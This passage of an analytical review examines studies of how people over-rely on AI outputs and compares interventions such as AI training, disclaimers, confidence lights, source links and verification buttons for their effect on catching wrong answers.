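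Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%). This overstates how often they verified anything, because rewording a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email also counted as critical thinking. They had also just read examples of critical thinking, such as checking whether code was accurate, which may have encouraged them to report it.

In their written answers, 114 of the 319 respondents described comparing output with an outside source or with what they already knew. One nurse checked a leaflet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 respondents described checking the sources the AI had cited. Others may have done either kind of check without mentioning it.

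Participants also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5 for each example. The table, calculated from the published coefficients, shows how the odds of reporting critical thinking changed with each extra point of confidence.

| One point more confidence in | Odds of reporting critical thinking |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | 0.50 times as high |
| One's own ability to do it without AI | 1.30 times as high |
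| One's own ability to evaluate the output | 1.36 times as high |

For an example with a 59% chance of critical thinking, one more point of confidence in the AI would be associated with a chance of about 42%, and one more point of confidence in doing the task unaided with a chance of about 65%.

Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation, so it can't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. A more charitable explanation, based on the earlier inequality, is that people who are confident in the AI expect few errors and, if they are right, have less reason to check. People who know the subject well find more errors and need less time for each check. Nobody examined whether the outputs in the 936 examples were correct, so the survey can't show how much of the missing critical thinking was overreliance and how much was a sensible use of time.

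The reasons people gave for not thinking critically, or for finding it hard, are more useful to someone designing a course. Trust in the AI came up most often (83 people), followed by difficulty getting the AI to improve a poor response (72), difficulty judging the output (58), tasks that seemed trivial (55) and lack of time (44). Training might help with the first three. Another 11 people said that critical thinking wasn't part of their job, including a marketing writer who left verification to colleagues. Lawyers in the Alabama and Illinois cases also relied on each other to check.

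### Four kinds of student writer

Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American public university. The students rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with 20 statements about how they used AI for academic writing. Hossain then sorted the students by which group of statements they agreed with most.

| Type | Share of students | Typical use |
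|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 34.3% | Deliberate use, with checks on the output |
| Instrumental | 30.9% | Limited tasks such as rephrasing a sentence |
| Dialogic | 30.4% | Developing a text over several exchanges |
| Dependent | 4.5% | Handing over the writing with little review |

Students' odds of being Dependent rather than Strategic fell by a factor of about 9 with each extra point on the seven-point AI-literacy scale. The estimate is imprecise because only 17 students were Dependent, and the 95% interval for that factor runs from about 3 to 30.

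Hossain measured literacy by asking students to rate themselves, although the abstract attributes the pattern to their "actual AI skills". One literacy statement was "I can detect errors and bias in AI-generated content", and one Strategic statement was "I verify facts in AI-generated text against authoritative sources." A student who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second, whether or not they actually check.

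The one-ninth figure also overstates the role of knowledge. The literacy score appears to be the average of two ratings, one for knowledge and one for experience with AI, and the analysis also included experience separately. With experience held constant, knowledge must rise by two points to raise the average by one. One point of knowledge therefore cuts the odds of being Dependent to about a third of what they were. An extra point of experience, at the same level of knowledge, more than doubles those odds.

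The Strategic group may also include students who avoid AI altogether. In answers to an open question, 47 of 361 students (13%) said they refused to use it on principle. Hossain says these students appeared in the scores as Strategic users who used AI very little. He also says they scored near the bottom on all four sets of statements, which contradicts his claim that every student averaged at least 5 out of 7 on one of the sets. If refusers did end up in the Strategic group, part of the link between inexperience and "strategic" use comes from people with no output to check.

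All 14 interviewees had come across invented citations, and students had mostly taught themselves to check instead of learning it in class. One engineering student said he went back to the textbook and tried to disprove what the AI had told him.

### Overestimating work done with ChatGPT

Surveys of checking usually have no right answer to compare with people's accounts. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Aalto University in Finland, had one because participants estimated their own test scores. In the first experiment, 246 Americans worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open beside each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering.

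Participants using AI solved about 13 of the 20 problems on average, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they thought they had solved about 17. A second experiment with 452 people produced the same pattern. It included its own group without AI and paid participants for judging their performance accurately.

Without AI, people who do badly on this kind of test tend to overestimate their scores most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. The pattern disappeared among the ChatGPT users because overestimation was common at every score level.

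Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical knowledge and better critical appraisal of AI were more confident in their answers but estimated their scores less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The study doesn't establish that literacy causes overconfidence, because participants rated their literacy after the test. People who wrongly believed they had done well with ChatGPT may have concluded that they were good with AI.

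Overestimating a score is different from accepting a wrong answer, but it may make people less willing to check. Someone who thinks 3 of their 20 answers are wrong, when 7 are, will underestimate the benefit of rechecking them by more than half.

AI users don't always overestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six problems. Every group scored higher on average than it had predicted, by 0.9 of a problem among those who hadn't used AI and 0.5 among those who had used it without extra support. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Predicting a test score may be a different judgement from rating finished work, so the Aalto result may not extend beyond tasks that people have just completed with a chatbot's help.

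### Courses that raise confidence

Many courses aim to make people feel competent with AI, and some, like the Mayo Clinic workshop, use that feeling as a measure of success. These courses risk raising people's confidence faster than their skill.

Judging from Lee and colleagues' survey, it matters what people become confident about. If the associations in the survey were causal, a course that raised only people's confidence in evaluating output, by one point, would increase the chance of critical thinking from 59% to about 66%. A course that also raised their confidence in the AI and in doing the task unaided would instead lower it to about 56%. A lesson that impresses trainees with what a model can do might therefore cancel out a lesson on how to evaluate its output.

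Confidence in evaluating output is helpful only if people can evaluate it. In the Aalto study, those who rated their critical appraisal highly were worse at judging their own results. A teacher could show trainees the gap between their confidence and their ability by giving them AI answers with known errors, asking how many errors they think they caught, and then telling them how many they actually caught. A questionnaire at the end of the course would record only their estimate.

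### What logs and browsing records show

The Aalto researchers also logged the conversations. Participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than the one required message per problem, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Welsch concludes that users "blindly trusted the system".

That conclusion is stronger than the log supports, because the problem stayed on the screen next to the chat and a participant could read the reply, rework the problem and reject the answer without sending another message. A second message to the same model would not have been an independent check either. Participants overestimated the number of problems they had solved by four, which is better evidence that they missed errors.

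Browsing records can show whether people open a source. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search page included an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

Even if every one of those clicks was an attempt to check the summary, people tried to check it on at most about 9% of visits. The true share is probably lower, since some people who click a result just want to visit that website. But people also search for things that don't need checking, such as a film's running time, and they may check an important answer later with another search. Google doesn't show summaries for a random set of searches, so the difference between 8% and 15% may partly reflect the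 kinds of questions people asked.

In Lee and colleagues' survey, about five times as many workers described checking against outside sources or their own knowledge as described checking the sources the AI had cited. If that is typical, a count of clicks on cited links will miss most checking. The nurse, for example, could have compared her leaflet with a printed guideline, and no log would have recorded it.

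A chatbot's developer can count how often users ask for a source or dispute a claim, but it normally can't tell whether they check an answer in a textbook or with a colleague. A user who says nothing may have checked the answer and found it correct. Low counts in logs are therefore weak evidence of overreliance unless researchers also know which answers were wrong and what users did with them.

### Why literacy scores can't predict what a course will do

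The studies of AI literacy seem to contradict one another. Students who rated their AI literacy highly said they verified more, and AI-literate programmers were less likely to take bad advice. But in the Aalto study, ChatGPT users with higher AI literacy judged their own work less accurately.

A tendency to rate oneself generously could explain both the student and the Aalto results. Students with this tendency would claim to understand AI and to check its output, so self-rated literacy would correlate with reported checking. Participants in the Aalto study with this tendency would claim high literacy and a high test score, so self-rated literacy would correlate with overconfidence. Both results would then provide little evidence about the effects of knowing about AI. Among the French pupils, answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with final scores.

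Measuring literacy with a quiz would reduce this problem, but careful people may still be more likely to choose to learn about AI. Suppose a company has 100 careful employees, who check 70% of important outputs, and 100 careless ones, who check 30%. It offers an optional course that has no effect. Sixty careful employees and 20 careless ones take it.

| | Careful | Careless | Outputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
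| Took the course | 60 | 20 | 60% |
| Did not take it | 40 | 80 | 43% |

The share of outputs that employees check is 17 percentage points higher among those who took the course than among those who didn't, even though the course taught them nothing. A survey comparing the two groups would make the course look effective.

Experience with the tool can hide an effect as well as create a false one. People who use chatbots every day learn more about them, but they may also hand over more of their work. In Hossain's data, knowledge and experience had opposite correlations with the outcome, so a literacy test that gave more weight to experience could make literacy look harmful. A two-hour course adds some knowledge but almost no experience, so a correlation that mixes the two can't predict the course's effect, even if everyone answered honestly.

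### Where surveys and experiments disagree

Surveys and experiments both show that stakes affect whether people check a model's output. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 116 people said they thought critically to avoid a bad outcome, such as a faulty formula or a suspended licence. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received pay and feedback.

The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. Forty-four workers blamed a lack of time for not checking, including a salesperson who risked losing their job if they missed a daily quota. But in Shaw and Nave's experiment, people given only 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice about as often as people with no limit. The workers may have cited time because it was an acceptable excuse, but it is at least as likely that a short puzzle is a poor model of a sales job, where checking one answer means contacting fewer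 customers.

The studies also disagree about general trust in AI. People with more of it were more likely to follow wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but it had no clear association with critical thinking in Lee and colleagues' survey. Lee and colleagues suggest that their questions about confidence in the AI on each task had already captured the effect of general trust. If so, a course might do better to discuss which tasks a model does well than to try to lower trust in AI as a whole.

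The findings differ most on how many people rely on AI too much. Hossain classified only 17 of 382 students (4.5%) as Dependent, yet Shaw and Nave's participants followed about four-fifths of the wrong answers they received while solving puzzles. Both findings could be accurate, since a student who usually checks can still accept a particular wrong answer, and Shaw and Nave's participants had little at stake. But Hossain suspects that students under-reported dependence, because interviewees tended to attribute it to other students or to their own past. A university that used his questionnaire to decide who in this sample needed training would pick only those 17 students, and could miss most of those who would accept a wrong answer.

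## Trials of warnings, source links and other changes to the product

A chatbot can show a warning, a link to a source or a rating of how likely its answer is to be right. These changes reach everyone who uses the chatbot, including people who would not be chosen for training based on a questionnaire. Users see them while deciding whether to accept an answer, so they don't have to remember what they learned in a course.

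### A traffic light for trained physicians

After the Lahore team found that planted errors could mislead physicians who had taken a 20-hour course, it tested a rating of this kind. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 72 physicians, all with AI training, assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the advice on three of the cases.

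Half of the physicians in the trial, the comparison group, saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, and a numerical rating and a coloured light for each piece of advice. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the team's earlier trial, errors in half of the cases had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. If the errors did as much harm this time, the added information recovered about half of the loss, though the two trials used different models and participants.

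According to the registry entry, copied on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models each rate their confidence in the advice, and the average determines the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. The table gives examples with invented ratings and a benchmark accuracy of 90%.

| Ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
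|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 70% | 85% | Red |
| 98%, 95%, 95% | 96% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

A single rating of 99% prevents a green light, so most good advice probably gets an orange one. The rule also has the odd effect that a better model would produce more red lights from the same ratings. If ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy were 80%, for example, the first row would be orange instead of red.

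### Information or more checking?

The light may have worked by marking wrong advice, without making physicians check anything. If it turned red for two of the three wrong recommendations and none of the right ones, a physician who accepted all the advice would get three cases right. One who ignored the red advice and guessed correctly on half of those cases would get four right without checking any references.

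Patients benefit either way, but the difference matters when the light is wrong, because a physician who trusts the light has moved their reliance from one set of models to another. The three rating models may share a mistake, and the registered plan lists GPT-5.1, which also produced the advice, as one of them. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself, which they might well make too. The light could therefore be less accurate in a hospital than in the trial.

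The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases, so some of it could have come from physicians making better use of correct advice that had a high rating. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group the real light and another a light that is always orange, then record how often each group opens other references.

Everyone in the trial had AI training (at least ten hours, according to the registry), so the result suggests that a signal can provide some benefit beyond training. The trial didn't test whether the signal would help untrained physicians as much.

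### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes that give users less information than the Lahore light. They gave 400 online participants two hard logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, earning a small bonus for correct answers. The advice on the logic questions was as likely to be wrong as right.

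One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words to which the model had assigned the lowest probability. The fourth group received an "implicit answer", which gave the argument or calculation but left people to work out the conclusion.

The table shows how often people followed the logic advice when it differed from their first answer, with d′ calculated from those shares.

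| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

People followed less wrong advice in all three groups, though the fall was only borderline significant for the disclaimer (p = 0.05). Bo and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance, a harder test, by dividing the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly (p = 0.04), and that result would not have been significant after correcting for testing three interventions. No intervention significantly improved people's final answers.

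None of the three improved the ratio on the jars either. If any move towards the advice counts as reliance, the implicit answer cut the share of harmful advice that people followed from 85% to 57%, but also cut the share of helpful advice they followed from 91% to 67%. d′ therefore barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.26, much as with course A in the worked example. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer.

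A more basic problem with highlighting is that it was based on the probability of the model choosing each word, which isn't the probability that the sentence is true. The software coloured a word strong red if its probability was below about 37%, and pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. A word in a true sentence can have a low probability because a synonym would fit as well, as with "about" and "roughly", and a false sentence can consist entirely of high-probability words. Participants were told what the colours meant but not how the software chose them. Bo and colleagues suggest that training might help people interpret such signals, which seems right, but it wouldn't make a word's probability a reliable guide to the truth.

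An earlier classroom experiment also gave some support for the disclaimer. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), 199 computer science students answered a one-mark question about databases alone, then revised their answers with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor's help was poor, and students lost an average of 0.10 of a mark while becoming more confident in their answers. Those whose tutor added disclaimers lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the others (p = 0.06). Describing the tutor's purpose to students beforehand or showing them its full hidden instructions did not significantly change their marks.

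The tutor mostly made answers worse, so students in the experiment generally did better by ignoring it. A disclaimer that made them ignore good help as often as bad help would have looked equally successful.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and source links, which most chatbots already provide. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented chatbot, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Each participant saw some answers with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers told participants not to do their own searches.

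| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

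Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers and slightly increased agreement with right ones. Likewise, explanations in the maze experiments helped only when they made an error easy to see.

Experts may get more from an explanation because they can judge the reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* calls explanations in ordinary language a key strength of language models because they can help physicians verify a diagnosis. But it says it is unclear how different kinds of explanation affect medical decisions.

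The benefit of sources was limited because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, people opened at least one a quarter of the time. They then answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they didn't open any and 19.5% when there were none to open. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. Most answers were still wrong when people opened a source, even though Kim and colleagues found that the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. Some people probably opened a page without finding the relevant passage, which is the second of the three checks on a citation.

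The effect is likely to be smaller in ordinary use. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened sources about 26% of the times they could, whereas people in Pew's browsing records clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries on 1% of visits. The study also used questions that people couldn't answer from memory and didn't let them check the answers any other way.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted the answer (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). In its wrong answer about Brazil, for example, Theta gave the country's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half, not two-thirds. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so those questions may simply have been easier to doubt. Still, the comparison suggests that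 software could help by pointing out contradictions, because users can confirm each one in seconds without leaving the page.

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT, first as they liked and then with sample follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, people gave the same final answer both times. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The study was small, but it is a reason for caution about the French workshop, where the clearest gain was in follow-up questions. In 7 of the 11 cases where people reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, they had checked sources.

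### A conversational tone and a button to verify

Product design can also make overreliance worse. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant one question, and it always gave false information. Some versions of the assistant were more conversational than others. One of its claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to McVerry (2026) in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

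People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that a machine is mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Teaching people about hallucination might not reduce the effect, because a person can know that chatbots invent facts and still warm to a conversational one. A developer could reduce it by making the assistant less conversational, though users may like the assistant less.

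The experiment also varied the warnings and checks that came with the answer. Some people saw a small icon warning that it might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before going on, some could choose whether to click the button, and the rest got none of these. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

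Some people who chose to click may already have had doubts, so the button may not account for all of the fall in their trust. The required check avoids this problem because users had no choice. But every answer was false, and the main outcome was how credible people found the answer, so the experiment can't show whether people who used the tool would still have trusted a correct one.

### Making people answer first

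Cognitive forcing means designing a product so that people have to think before they can accept its advice, for instance by making them answer first or wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021, before chatbots were common, that it could reduce overreliance on AI in decision-making. Bo and colleagues classify their three interventions as cognitive forcing. The implicit answer fits this definition most closely, because it gave people no conclusion to copy.

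Bo and colleagues point out that answering before seeing the advice can itself be a form of cognitive forcing. Everyone in their experiment answered first, yet the group with unchanged advice still followed 56% of the wrong advice. The students with the database tutor also answered first, and their marks fell after they consulted it. Considerable overreliance evidently remains even when people answer first. Neither experiment could measure how much overreliance answering first prevents, because neither had a group that saw the advice straight away.

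Answering a logic question before seeing the model's answer takes a minute or two, but doing the same for a memo means writing the memo, which removes most of the reason to use a model. A product could instead have users note the conclusion they expect, or the three facts that matter most, before the draft appears. That would give them something to compare the draft with, and might also make them less likely to miss what it leaves out, an error that Skitka's training didn't reduce.

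### How the effects compare with training

Few training studies counted both kinds of mistake, but Puppart and Aru's trial of a literacy text did, so its results can be compared with these. The last column, calculated from the same figures, shows when each change leads to more correct decisions than making no change.

| Change | Wrong answers accepted (points) | Right answers rejected (points) | Change in d′ | Helps if the share of wrong answers is |
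|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute literacy text | −7 | +18 | −0.36 | Above 71% |
| Disclaimer | −12 | −5 | +0.44 | Anything |
| Uncertainty highlighting | −18 | +14 | +0.09 | Above 44% |
| Implicit answer | −19 | +8 | +0.27 | Above 30% |
| Explanation, no sources | +5 | −11 | +0.17 | Below 71% |
| Sources, no explanation | −10 | −6 | +0.49 | Anything |
| Sources added to an explanation | −6 | −2 | +0.27 | Anything |

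The rows come from different tasks, and the literacy trial had only 36 students, so the table can't establish that a disclaimer works better than a text. The disclaimer figures cover only the logic questions. None of the product changes raised d′ as much as pay and feedback did in Shaw and Nave's third experiment (+0.91).

The last column shows why overreliance alone is a poor measure of these features. Highlighting and the implicit answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but both would lead to worse decisions with a model that is usually right. Explanations increased overreliance, yet with such a model they would lead to more correct decisions, because people would reject fewer right answers. A hospital might still decide against explanations if the extra mistakes were dangerous.

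People may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the product gives them information about the particular answer in front of them, as sources and the Lahore light do. The disclaimer and the literacy text carry much the same message, so the disclaimer's better result might instead come from its timing. That seems less likely, because adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference in Skitka's flight simulations.

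Training and product changes could strengthen each other. For example, a course could teach people to find the relevant passage behind a link, since most of the clicks in Kim and colleagues' experiment seem not to have led people to it. Testing this would take four groups: one given both the course and the links, one given only the course, one given only the links, and one given neither.

### When the warning appears every day

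The usual objection to warnings is that people stop noticing them. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue, in which users learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded. They expect a fixed disclaimer to work best for new or occasional users, and suggest varying its wording or showing it only when errors are likely. Bo, Kumar and colleagues also caution that the effect may wear off.

These trials were too short to test the objection. Someone who uses a chatbot at work might see more than eight disclaimers in a morning, but participants saw only one answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment, four in Bo and colleagues', six in the Lahore trial and eight in Kim and colleagues'.

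Warnings also look more trustworthy in the laboratory than they would be in practice, because laboratory error rates are higher. A disclaimer on every answer is justified half of the time if half of the answers are wrong, but only one time in 20 if one answer in 20 is wrong. A selective signal does better, but it also becomes less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of the answers are wrong, about 89% of red lights mark wrong answers, but if one in 20 is wrong, only about 30% do.

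| Wrong answers out of 100 | Red lights on wrong answers | Red lights on right answers | Red lights that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |

If checking is easy, the red light is useful even though about 70% of red lights are false alarms when the model is usually right. Users may still conclude from the false alarms that the light is useless. In the earlier citation example, the one-minute look-up would save about 17 minutes on average when the light is red. When the light isn't red, only about 1% of the citations are wrong, and the look-up would save less time than it takes.

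Users are unlikely to work this out from experience, because they notice that most red lights don't lead to an error. A short lesson could explain it, and it may be one of the more useful things to teach people about a product with such a signal. A longer trial could test whether they would keep checking, by planting errors in the first week and again after three months, then comparing how many errors people catch each time with and without the light.
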